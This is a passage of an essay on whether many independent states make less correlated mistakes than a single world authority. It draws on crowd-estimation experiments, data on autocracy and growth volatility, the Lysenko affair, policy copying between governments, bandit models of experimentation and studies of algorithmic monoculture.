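Real judges talk, read the news and copy people who seem to know more. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how such influence affects a crowd's estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times, earning money for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth and more for closer ones.

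For two of the questions, students learned nothing about each other's answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw every individual estimate. The researchers varied which questions received which treatment. Students got no reward for agreeing, so their only reason to use other people's answers was to improve their own.

The estimates of students who saw other answers became much more alike, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so someone who consulted the group would have found twelve people in close agreement around a wrong number. Even so, the students became more confident.

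This confidence was partly justified, though Lorenz and colleagues treat it as a trap. If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, the diversity prediction theorem implies that the average individual error must fall. Students therefore did gain, on average, by listening to each other. But the group lost its outliers, including those who had been near the truth when most people were far from it. That loss hardly matters for a single pooled estimate, but it matters a great deal if each judge acts separately and the outcome depends on at least one of them being right.

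Communication often helped in later experiments. In Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information*, sharing estimates within groups improved accuracy by a similar amount whether people saw all the estimates or only the average. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an earlier experiment in which people judged proportions in groups of six. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of interaction and to 9.8 after a second. These figures measure individual error, so they don't conflict with the Zurich result.

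*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports that combining the answers of small groups produced less error than combining the answers of individuals. Each group discussed general-knowledge questions face to face and had no contact with the other groups. A minute of discussion was enough to produce this improvement, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Discussion probably helped people correct one another's slips, and keeping the groups separate prevented one group's mistake from spreading to the rest.

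Communication doesn't always help, though. In *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision*, pairs of people judging colours agreed sooner but less accurately when they communicated. The same paper describes an online test by Simoiu and colleagues, with 1,000 questions on 50 topics, in which social influence improved some crowds and led others to herd.

Differences between the crowds may explain much of this. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of how far a few people dominate the group's communication and how the first estimates are distributed. In the Zurich data, for example, most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average well above the truth. Low guessers who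 saw this average raised their estimates, which by luck slightly reduced the group's collective error.

### What a plural world would need

Societies can listen to one another and still spread their risk, as long as they don't always do what the majority thinks best. In the earlier example of 101 societies, shared evidence misleads them in a fifth of cases. Each society could follow the world majority on a certain share of questions, chosen at random, and act on its own judgement on the rest.

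| How often each society follows the majority | Average share of societies in error | Chance that all err together |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 1 in 31 billion |
| Half the time | 30% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 90% of the time | 22% | 2.6% |
| 99% of the time | 20% | 16% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

Societies that follow the majority half the time get half of the benefit of pooling, and the chance that they all fail together remains tiny. Most of the danger arises when they come close to always following the majority. Societies that always follow it are no safer from total failure than a singleton that decides by world vote, even if they are independent states.

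These figures assume, perhaps too generously, that when the evidence is misleading, a fifth of the societies still judge correctly, and do so independently of one another. If some cases fooled every society, even rarely, the chance of all societies failing together could not fall below the chance of such a case, however many societies there were. A plural world therefore needs some societies that rely on different evidence or methods.

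Collective judgement also needs societies that will act on a minority view, which may be the hardest condition to meet. In the example, a society's own judgement is right 60 per cent of the time and the majority's 80 per cent. A government that knew this and cared only about its own people would follow the majority every time. If all governments did so, they would halve their average rate of error but lose nearly all their protection against failing together. The seed companies of 1970 were in much the same position. Some societies would have to dissent for other reasons, such as different needs, religious conviction, distrust or national pride.

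## Whether independent states and cultures make independent mistakes

If governments tend to follow the majority, a world of about 200 sovereign states may contain far fewer than 200 independent judgements. Economic data can test premise 1 on a small scale by showing whether countries ruled by a few people have more extreme economic results than countries ruled by many. Premise 2, that separate decision-makers make less correlated errors, depends on how closely countries' policies and values change together.

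### Fewer decision-makers, wider swings

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, conjectures that the more a society concentrates authority, the more volatile its performance will be. He compares a society's wealth to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who act independently. If each manager's return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, replacing one manager with 25 equally able ones leaves the expected return unchanged but cuts the standard deviation to 4 points.

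A country with one powerful ruler may get Lee Kuan Yew, whom many credit with Singapore's prosperity, or Idi Amin. Sah claims that, other things being equal, human fallibility makes the performance of centralised societies vary more widely than that of decentralised ones. He doesn't claim that the two perform equally well on average.

Defenders of central authority reply that it can coordinate better and that a country with few top posts can fill them more carefully. Sah accepts both points but thinks they have limits. Coordination requires communication, which is slow and fallible. Careful selection also loses some of its value once candidates learn to pass the test. Imperial China chose its officials by examination for many centuries, but no examiner can foresee which abilities a country will need a generation later. A larger and more varied group of leaders is more likely to include someone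 with those abilities.

Losses can also lead to further losses. If a country's wealth falls below some threshold, its credit may collapse and its industries may decay, so that even competent later governments do badly. A society with wider swings in wealth crosses such a threshold more often, and one bad dictator can ruin it for many years.

Concentrated authority also makes good and bad officials arrive in batches. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, extend their two-leader model of succession to organisations of any size. Good managers choose a good successor with probability q₁ and bad managers with a lower probability, q₂. In the long run, the share of good managers, z, has to reproduce itself:

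z = zq₁ + (1 − z)q₂, so z = q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂)

Suppose q₁ is 80 per cent and q₂ is 40 per cent. Two-thirds of managers are then good in the long run, whoever does the choosing. If each of 100 officials chooses one successor, about 67 will be good, with a standard deviation of about 5. If one head chooses all 100, including the next head, the average is still 67 but the standard deviation is about 19, because a good head appoints about 80 good officials and a bad one about 40.

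The correlation between any two officials chosen by the same head is (q₁ − q₂)², which is 0.16 here. By the earlier formula, these 100 officials are equivalent to only about 6 independent ones. A world authority with thousands of ministries would have the same weakness if one office chose all their officials.

### The growth record

Almeida and Ferreira tested Sah's conjecture in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (2002) by comparing democracies with autocracies, where fewer people usually hold power. Growth rates varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and more over time within each autocracy. So did some measures of policy. Both the best and the worst economic performers were more likely to be autocracies. Citing their paper, Caplan reports in *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* that the variance of growth was 4.5 times larger in dictatorships,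 which makes the standard deviation about 2.1 times larger.

In *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, Knutsen (2018) found the same pattern in much longer records, which cover 184 countries and go back to 1789. The table shows average annual growth in income per person, calculated decade by decade.

| Annual growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
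| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Worst tenth of decades | Below −1.6% | Below +0.1% |
| Worst twentieth of decades | Below −2.7% | Below −0.5% |

An economy that shrinks by 2.7 per cent a year loses about a quarter of its output in a decade. Several autocracies were poorer per person in 2000 than in 1950, but none of the relatively democratic countries were.

Richer or more stable countries might be more likely to become democracies. When Knutsen compared each country with itself at different times, the link between autocracy and volatility weakened. It was still statistically significant when he used a finer scale of democracy, but not when he classified countries only as democratic or not. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Electing for stability*, compared countries separately in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, allowing for differences such as climate,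 religion and legal tradition. Democracy reduced volatility in every decade, by about a fifth to a half of a standard deviation. They also used a population's ancestral exposure to the medieval Church to predict democracy, on the theory that Church marriage rules broke up clans and encouraged participatory government. This too suggested that democracy reduces volatility, though the evidence was weaker when they left out rich countries.

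The averages don't fit the simple version of the conjecture, in which centralisation changes only the spread. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) distinguishes personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, which have strong parties or other institutions. Between 1961 and 2010, democracies grew by 2.4 per cent a year on average, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31 per cent and personalist ones by 1.37 per cent. Growth varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so personalist regimes took larger risks without growing faster on average. Blattman and colleagues suggest several reasons for their slower growth, including conflict, low private investment and frightened subordinates telling a ruler what he wants to hear.

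### Whether rulers' mistakes explain the swings

If good and bad rulers caused the wide swings in autocracies' growth, growth should be fairly steady during one autocrat's time in office and change when another takes over. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that growth varied more within rulers' terms than between rulers. In one set of 107 countries, the standard deviation of autocracies' growth was 5.1 percentage points within terms and 3.3 between rulers. Even the variation between rulers was mostly noise. When he simulated growth in which rulers made no difference, their averages still differed by 2.9 points, because a few good or bad years can dominate the average for a short reign. In a smaller sample, however, the differences between autocrats were nearly twice what chance would produce.

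Easterly thinks the evidence better fits the idea that democracies are good at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in commodity prices. He also warns that autocracies tend to be poor, prone to war and dependent on exporting raw materials. When he accounted for such differences, autocracy no longer reliably predicted volatility. Easterly and Pennings later found, in *Leader Value Added*, that few leaders had a measurable effect on growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democratic leaders.

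The best evidence that individual autocrats affect economic growth comes from a 2005 study by the economists Jones and Olken, which Knutsen describes. They looked at leaders who died of natural causes in office, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did. Easterly calls this the most rigorous work in support of benevolent autocrats, but he considers the effects too small and short-lived to explain the economic miracles attributed to such leaders.

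The evidence that growth varies more in autocracies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rulers' mistakes are the reason. Dividing power may help mainly because more people can respond when something goes wrong. The variance of growth in autocracies is 2.3 times that in democracies on Knutsen's figures and 4.5 times on Almeida and Ferreira's. Even if averaging out mistakes explained the whole difference, a democracy would have only about two to five times as many effectively independent judgements as an autocracy, despite involving far more people in its decisions. This estimate is crude because outside shocks inflate both variances.

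All of this evidence concerns how states divide power internally. It counts heavily against a world dictatorship but much less against a world democracy, which could also have many decision-makers. A world democracy would still have no foreign countries that had decided differently, and the history of Soviet biology suggests how valuable such countries can be.

### Lysenko and what ended his rule

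The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and taught that plants could pass on traits acquired from their environment. He became president of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. In the summer of 1948 he organised a session of the academy with Stalin's approval, and the state then prohibited research in genetics (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, 2019). Over the whole campaign, more than 3,000 biologists lost their posts or went to prison. Nikolai Vavilov, the academy's first president and once Lysenko's mentor, had died in prison in 1943.

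In the Soviet Union, Lysenko both promoted his theories and ran the academy that should have tested them. With state backing, his mistake spread to laboratories, classrooms and farms across a sixth of the Earth's land. In a country with several independent scientific authorities, his theories might have dominated one institute and failed in another.

Governments allied with Moscow also adopted the doctrine, though not always with the same severity. In Poland, the geneticist Wacław Gajewski opposed it and lost all contact with students, but the authorities let him continue his research. Several formally independent states thus made the same mistake because they shared a patron.

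Stalin's death in 1953 made criticism safer. In October 1955 a large group of Soviet scientists sent the Communist Party a 21-page memorandum against Lysenko, the first of a series that became known as the Letter of Three Hundred. Lysenko resigned as the academy's president the following year. But he won the support of Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, and returned to the post in 1961. He lost his power for good only after Khrushchev was removed from office in 1964, sixteen years after the ban.

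Soviet scientists therefore did much of the correcting themselves, at great risk, and had to wait for two rulers to leave office. But they also had help from geneticists abroad, who had kept working, discovered the structure of DNA and bred hybrid corn by methods that Lysenko rejected. This gave his critics successes to cite and, once the ban ended, an active field to rejoin. If a world authority had imposed the same ban, similar protest might still have ended it, but everyone would have had to resume genetics from where it had stopped. Nobody can say how much longer the doctrine would have lasted without foreign competition, because that competition was present throughout.

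### Divided Europe and united China

After Rome fell, no ruler reunited most of Europe, but a series of dynasties reunited China. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's division protected innovators. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory, while books and letters carried ideas to educated readers across the continent. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's failure to rebuild anything like the Roman Empire made modern economic growth possible.

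The usual example compares two maritime ventures. Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming court sent out seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He, some of which reached East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages, and China had no second government that could continue them. The king of Portugal turned Christopher Columbus down, but the monarchs of Spain eventually backed him. A divided continent works like the polyarchy described earlier, in which a project needs only one approval. If each of five courts independently backed one venture in five, about two-thirds of ventures would find a backer.

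Division also led to terrible wars. The Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, killed several million people in central Europe, and rivalry between European states later spread their wars to other continents. But unity didn't guarantee peace. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, killed perhaps 20 million people.

The comparison is also vulnerable to hindsight, because historians who know that Europe succeeded can credit any way in which it differed from China. India was also divided for long periods but did not industrialise first, and Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before its economy took off. China led the world in printing and gunpowder under the Song dynasty, though the Song had powerful neighbours and may count as partly divided. A fair test would compare all the large regions of the world, united and divided, but there are too few of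 them to settle much, and the first industrial revolution happened only once.

Even the Ming example doesn't show that the decision was an error. Zheng He's fleets were enormously expensive displays of imperial power, so stopping them may have been sensible. The decision is still a good example of premise 1, since one court settled the matter for the whole of China.

Political division also did not stop Europeans from making the same mistakes. Courts in Catholic and Protestant territories executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, and physicians across the continent bled their patients for centuries. Printing presses spread manuals for finding witches as well as new science. These errors were correlated, but their timing differed. The Dutch Republic had stopped executing people for witchcraft before the trials in some German territories reached their height in the 1620s. A traveller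 between the two could have seen that the Dutch came to no harm by leaving supposed witches alone.

### Governments that copy one another

Modern governments can learn of one another's decisions within minutes. In March 2020 most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, imposed similar restrictions against COVID-19 within about two weeks, although their epidemics were at different stages. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues found that governments were following one another (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020). Countries with stronger democratic structures were slower to act but more sensitive to what other countries did.

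That last finding complicates the evidence on growth, because democracies may be individually steadier but more likely to go wrong together. When societies' growth is correlated, adding more societies can't reduce the variance of their average growth below a limit proportional to both the correlation and each society's own variance. On Knutsen's figures, that individual variance is 2.3 times as large for autocracies. A world of many democracies would therefore be steadier than a world of many autocracies unless growth was more than 2.3 times as correlated among the democracies.

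Copying other countries may have been wiser than ignoring them, because every government faced the same virus and knew little about it. Although governments acted at about the same time, their policies diverged widely over the next two years. But if closing schools did more harm than good, as some critics now believe, dozens of countries made that error in the same fortnight. Sweden kept its schools open for younger children, which gave researchers a comparison they would otherwise have lacked.

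Governments copied one another's policies before the internet too. Starting with Indiana in 1907, dozens of American states passed laws allowing the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. Denmark, Germany, Norway and Sweden passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1934. These countries had very different governments, but many of their scientists and officials had accepted the same eugenic ideas. The laws rested on bad science about heredity as well as bad values. Britain considered a similar law and rejected it, and most Catholic countries never adopted one, partly because the Church condemned the practice. Religious doctrine had no bearing on whether the science was sound, but it kept some countries' decisions independent when scientific debate did not.

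Robin Hanson attributes such agreement to the rise of a worldwide elite. In *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that prominent people in each country want the respect of their counterparts abroad, so they tend to adopt the same policies without a world government forcing them to. Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, for example, though Iran has long allowed paid donation.

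Hanson's explanation is plausible for policies that professionals discuss at international meetings, such as medical ethics and the regulation of nuclear power. But he doesn't measure how often countries agree, and anyone can find striking cases by choosing topics on which they do. Countries still differ greatly over guns, drugs, capital punishment and how to pay for health care. They agree only partly even on nuclear power, which Germany has abandoned and France relies on.

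### Fewer cultures, or more different ones

Hanson's larger worry is about culture, which changes more slowly than policy and influences what people regard as a mistake. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (Quillette, 2024), he treats cultures as biologists treat populations. Their norms change partly at random, and for most of history harmful changes died out because the cultures that adopted them shrank, starved or lost wars. He argues that this requires many separate cultures and strong selection among them, and that both have declined. Peasant villages merged into nations, which are now merging into something like a global culture, while peace and prosperity keep failing cultures alive. Norms also change faster than they used to.

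Companies often develop bad internal cultures, but there are millions of companies, and the bad ones go bankrupt. If there were only a few companies and none could fail, harmful habits could accumulate in all of them. Hanson thinks humanity is now close to this position. His main example is the fall in birth rates, which he attributes largely to changes in shared norms about education, work and marriage.

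The best evidence against a single world culture comes from surveys. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. National values diverged over that period, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries changed much more than the rest of the world. Values converged within regions, however, and geographic distance became a better predictor of how much two countries' values differed.

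This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that all cultures are merging, but it doesn't show that 200 nations are independent of one another. If neighbours are becoming more alike, the number of separate experiments may be closer to the number of regions. The survey also measures what ordinary people say they value, not whether their governments' experts agree with one another, so Hanson could still be right about elites even if he is wrong about mass culture.

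People with different values may also behave alike. More than half of all countries, including Brazil, Iran, Italy and South Korea, now have too few births to replace their populations without immigration. The people of these four countries would disagree about a great deal, but cheap contraception, city life and longer schooling affect them all. Whether low fertility is an error is disputed, and many of its causes are things people want. But if it is an error, most of the world will have made it despite giving different answers to values surveys.

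The survey results are also weaker evidence about selection than about variety. Hanson's argument requires both many cultures and some process that removes bad norms. Cultures could remain very different and all drift in harmful directions, as long as none suffered enough to change its norms or lose influence.

### How many experiments 200 states amount to

Nobody has measured the correlation between countries' policy mistakes, so the world has no agreed effective number. But the unequal size of countries already removes most of the apparent variety. When societies differ in size but are otherwise independent and equally volatile, their effective number is one divided by the sum of their squared shares:

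effective number = 1 / Σw²

Here w is each society's share of the world's population. India and China each have between 17 and 18 per cent, and these two shares alone cap the effective number at about 16. Including every other country lowers it to about 14. The population-weighted total for 200 perfectly independent states would therefore vary as much as the total for 14 equally populous ones.

Correlation lowers the figure further. If the mistakes of every pair of states had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number would be about 6, and at 0.3 it would be about 3. The evidence doesn't establish either correlation. The rush of restrictions in 2020 suggests a high value for sudden crises that every government watches. Persistent differences over guns and health care suggest a lower one for ordinary policy. On this measure, a count of sovereign states overstates the number of independent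 experiments by a factor of at least 14, and perhaps by 30 or more.

Total loss depends instead on whether at least one society avoids the error, and for that purpose a small country can count as much as China. The record here is more encouraging for a plural world. Foreign biologists kept genetics alive while Lysenko suppressed it, Britain refused to pass a sterilisation law, and Sweden kept many of its schools open. So premise 2 appears to be true, since separate states' errors are less correlated than those of a single procedure applied everywhere.

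But these cases are well known partly because somebody dissented, which gave everyone else a comparison. If every society has made the same mistake, historians are much less likely to have noticed it, because they have no country that avoided it to compare with. The known errors therefore probably make states look more independent than they are.

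## Whether one planner could experiment as well as many

So far, variety has mostly served as insurance, because some societies may survive what ruins the others. Variety also helps people find better ways of doing things, as foreign corn breeders did while Lysenko dominated Soviet biology. But a world authority could order its own trials, and it might run more of them than separate states do. If it ran them well, there would be much less support for premise 5, that a single procedure cannot obtain equal independence by varying itself.

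### Trying things and using what works

The standard model of this kind of search is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, much as a government faces several policies with unknown results. Each pull gives a reward and some information about that machine, but none about the others. To win as much as possible over many pulls, the gambler has to balance *exploitation*, playing the machine with the best record, against *exploration*, playing machines whose records are too short to judge.

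A *greedy* player always picks the option with the best record so far. Suppose an old treatment cures exactly half of all patients and a new one cures 60 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. A health ministry gives the new treatment to one patient after another for as long as it has cured at least half of them, and otherwise returns permanently to the old one. The first patient has a 40 per cent chance of not being cured, which would end the trial immediately. Including later runs of bad luck, the probability that the ministry abandons the better treatment is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

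If ten ministries did this without seeing one another's results, the chance that all ten would abandon the new treatment would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If they pooled every result as it came in and followed the same rule, they would act like one ministry, and the chance would again be two-thirds. Societies that follow a greedy rule can therefore learn less when they share everything.

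A single ministry can avoid this trap with a better rule. The *upper confidence bound* rule gives every option a score and picks the highest. In a common version:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of trials across all options, n is the number of trials of this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as this option is tried more.

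Suppose an established crop has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and a new one in 2 of 4, so t is 104. The established crop scores 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, and the new one scores 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02. The scores only rank the crops, so it doesn't matter that one exceeds 1. The rule picks the new crop despite its worse record. If the new crop keeps succeeding half the time, the rule returns to the established one once the new crop has had about 58 trials. It never drops the new crop permanently, because the bonus for an unused option slowly rises as t grows.

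One procedure can therefore explore systematically without competition. But this rule tries every option at least once, which is sensible for crops but reckless for a virus that might kill everybody. In simple bandit problems, the player survives every pull and results arrive promptly. Results for the water additive did not arrive promptly.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Suppose a policy trial costs 3 and its lessons are worth 2 to each of ten societies. Any society that ran the trial alone would lose 1, so none does. A planner who counted every society's gains would run it, because the total benefit is 20 and the net gain is 17.

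Free-riding can also prevent a trial that would be worthwhile for a single society. If the trial costs 1, each society would rather run it than go without the lessons, but would prefer another to run it. If the ten can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each runs the trial about 7 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and there is a 46 per cent chance that nobody does. With only two societies, the chance is 25 per cent.

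In 1999 the economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris extended the bandit problem to several players who can all see one another's results. Each player is tempted to leave the exploring to the others. An *encouragement effect* may counter this temptation, as a player experiments more now because good results would persuade others to experiment later. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) analyses a case without this effect. In that case, adding players never makes anyone experiment more and usually makes each player experiment less. Players also experiment less when they receive information from outside the group.

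A simpler model, published by Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps in 2005, shows how much a planner could gain. In it, a single success proves that the risky option is good. Suppose a familiar policy yields 1 a year, and a new policy is equally likely to be good or worthless. If the new policy is good, it brings each society a large success about once in 20 years, for an average yield of 2 a year. Everyone discounts future benefits at 5 per cent a year.

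Let p be the current probability that the new policy is good. A year's trial in one society costs 1 − 2p in expected yield. It also has roughly a 0.05p chance of producing a success, after which every society can switch for good and gain 1 a year, worth 1/0.05 = 20 to each. A decision-maker who counts the benefits to N societies should stop when the cost equals the benefit:

1 − 2p = 0.05p × 20N, so p = 1/(N + 2)

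A society that counts only its own benefit gives up when p falls to one-third, which takes about 14 years of trials without a success. A planner who counts the benefit to all ten societies continues until p falls to one-twelfth. That takes about 48 society-years of such trials, or just under five years if all ten societies run the trial at once. If the policy is good, the lone society gives up on it half the time and the planner does so about 9 per cent of the time.

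Ten separate societies may do no better than one. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, they never push p below one-third, so their trials total at most about 14 society-years. But Keller, Rady and Cripps also found equilibria in which players keep swapping roles and gather nearly as much information as a planner would, though they gather it too slowly. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) develops further strategies of this kind.

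Secrecy can also change the result. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see what others try but not how it turns out. A player may keep experimenting after a failure so that the others think the experiment succeeded and experiment too. Players in this model always experiment more than they would if outcomes were public, and sometimes more than they should. Free-riding is a serious problem for a plural world, but its size depends on what societies can see and how they respond to one another.

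### Central and local searches for policy

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try social experiments "without risk to the rest of the country." Callander and Harstad (2013) point out in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that such an experiment might also not benefit the rest of the country, if the state tries something that suits only itself.

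The model has two districts with different ideal policies. Each district chooses which policy to develop and then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve it. After seeing the results, each can keep its own policy or adopt the other's. An ideal planner would have the districts experiment with policies closer together than their ideals, so that either could adopt the other's successful policy without giving up much of what it prefers. When the districts choose for themselves, they never move closer together, and if their preferences are moderately similar, they move further apart. Each makes its policy less attractive to the other so that the other will run its own experiment instead of waiting to copy.

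In one example, two districts have ideal policies 0.5 apart on some scale. Each experiment costs 0.3 and succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 1. The harm from an unsuitable policy is half the square of its distance from the ideal. Under these assumptions, the planner would place the two experiments 0.25 apart. The districts would place them 0.8 apart, although both would be better off if they used their ideal policies.

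Callander and Harstad treat this divergence as pure waste because, in their model, an experiment's chance of success doesn't depend on which policy it uses or on whether the other district succeeds. If similar policies tended to share hidden flaws, as the corn hybrids of 1970 did, some of the divergence would be useful because it would make both experiments less likely to fail together.

They observe that a benevolent and powerful central government could order the ideal experiments. They then study a less capable one that lets two districts experiment and later imposes one policy on both. This is always inefficient once the results are in, because a district may have to give up a policy that suits it better. But the prospect can make districts experiment more and choose policies closer together, since each wants its own policy to be chosen. The incentive to experiment is strongest when the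 other district will probably fail, because a district that hasn't experimented might then have to adopt its neighbour's failed policy. The drawback for a world that also wants insurance is that everybody ends up with the same policy.

Other models disagree about when centralisation helps. Strumpf, in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that a central government innovates more if local governments are similar or numerous, because local governments ignore what others learn from their trials. Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, find that decentralisation produces more learning if and only if the districts are similar enough. Similarity thus favours the centre in one model and the districts in the other, so neither result is a safe general rule about world government.

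The benefit of parallel search also depends on how hard the problem is. *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) used mathematics and computer simulations to study organisations whose units search in parallel and then combine what they find. The benefit first rises and then falls as good policies become harder to find, because one searcher can solve an easy problem alone, and even many searchers may find little worth combining on a very hard one. The units belonged to federated organisations, so a singleton could in principle use the same method.

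### One system made from many

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the most detailed recent case that one system can match many. They ask whether it is bad for all employers to use the same hiring algorithm. They reject a quick analogy with crop monoculture and use simulations to compare three arrangements.

Each simulation has 1,000 candidates, whose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Employers see only noisy scores, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5:

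- In an *ordinary monoculture*, every firm uses the same noisy score for each candidate.
- In a *polyculture*, every firm has its own score, with an independent error.
- In an *ensemble monoculture*, every firm uses the average of all the scores from the polyculture.

Hedden and Raghavan ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of firms they tested, and measured the true quality of the people hired. The ensemble always did best, the polyculture did slightly worse, and the ordinary monoculture did worse still. In the polyculture, each hiring decision uses only one firm's score, while the ensemble uses every score in every decision.

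Hedden and Raghavan also tested exploration. In their main bandit model, people arrive one after another and choose whichever of two options has the better record. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a small initial sample that everyone shares. After 1,000 choices, an observer who could see every result was less likely to identify the better option in the monoculture than in the polyculture, and adding groups improved the polyculture's performance. They prove that the polyculture does better for any two unequal options if the process runs long enough. The reason is the same as with the ten health ministries.

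Hiring is different because two firms can't employ the same person at once. Most firms therefore have to hire candidates below the top of the list, and they learn about those candidates in the process. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, the polyculture still beat the ordinary monoculture. An ensemble that began with all the firms' initial information did best. It lost far less through poor choices than the polyculture and was about as good at revealing the best candidates.

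Policies are more like the options in the main bandit model, since nothing stops every society from adopting the same tax system. Hedden and Raghavan say that in such cases their theorem gives a strong reason to favour polyculture. But the theorem assumes greedy choice, so it does not apply to a planner that uses the upper confidence bound rule, which is not greedy.

Many decision-makers don't guarantee variety either. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms can each use a private algorithm or a slightly more accurate shared one. Both sensibly choose the shared one, but on average they hire weaker candidates than they would have with their private algorithms. A planner could forbid sharing. However, related work shows that firms free to choose their methods lose only a limited amount by sharing, because a firm gains by finding good candidates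 its rivals have missed.

Hedden and Raghavan caution that pooling may be too expensive, because somebody has to collect all the information and build all the models that separate firms would have used. To pool the hunches of thousands of hiring managers, for example, a designer would have to ask every one of them, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. They also assume that separate firms make independent errors, though they consider this implausible. Correlated errors reduce the advantage of both the polyculture and the ensemble over an ordinary monoculture, so a planner would still have to show that the parts it pooled were independent.

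They also warn that although a single system could produce any result with the right algorithm, "in practice, there is no social planner" to choose that algorithm. Users want the best restaurant tonight rather than to test a doubtful one for the benefit of future diners. This caveat applies less to a singleton, which would be a social planner and could require people to explore. Google and Netflix already do some of this by sometimes showing users items with lower estimated quality to learn about them. But unlike a singleton, these companies have rivals that might overtake them if they stopped learning.

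The hiring results also concern average quality, not the risk of total loss. To reduce that risk too, a planner would have to pool what its provinces learned but let them keep acting differently.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Every bandit problem begins with a list of machines, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that in real life somebody has to discover what the options are. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Nobody would hold a race or a poetry contest if they knew the winner in advance. He argued that economists who assume everyone already knows which goods are scarce and how to make them cheaply leave out the problem that competition solves.

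Much of the useful knowledge in a society consists of people's ability to notice opportunities, and Hayek thought that they could not fully describe this ability to a government agency. This makes it hard for any planner to pool information. A shopkeeper may not know that she can spot an unmet demand until a rise in prices prompts her to look for one, so a planner could survey every shopkeeper without learning what any of them would have noticed.

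Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter. To know what share of the useful facts it had found, an observer would need to know all of them already, which would make competition unnecessary. He thought the only possible test was to compare societies that use competition with those that don't, and that historically those with competition had clearly done better. That is a reasonable reading of the twentieth century's planned economies, but the societies being compared also differed in many other ways.

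Hayek's argument also concerns firms more than states. Firms compete under common laws and learn quickly from prices what customers want. Governments receive no such signal, and a bad government can last for decades. A singleton could protect property and allow markets everywhere, and so keep most of the discovery that Hayek described. But it would lose competition between legal systems, so nobody would find out what people could do under laws it had forbidden or never thought of.

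Hayek was most worried about a majority with the power to stop a few people from experimenting. New methods spread when those willing to try them succeed and others have to imitate them. The people who would have to change often don't want to, and may vote to prevent the experiment. In a world of independent countries, they can stop it only in their own.

### The drift toward what already works

An organisation may stop exploring even if nobody forbids it. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March argued that exploitation has a built-in advantage over exploration. Improving a familiar method usually brings benefits soon and fairly reliably, while trying a new one brings them late, if at all, and often to somebody else. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore keep moving effort toward what it already does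 well. This makes it more efficient for a while but unable to adapt when conditions change.

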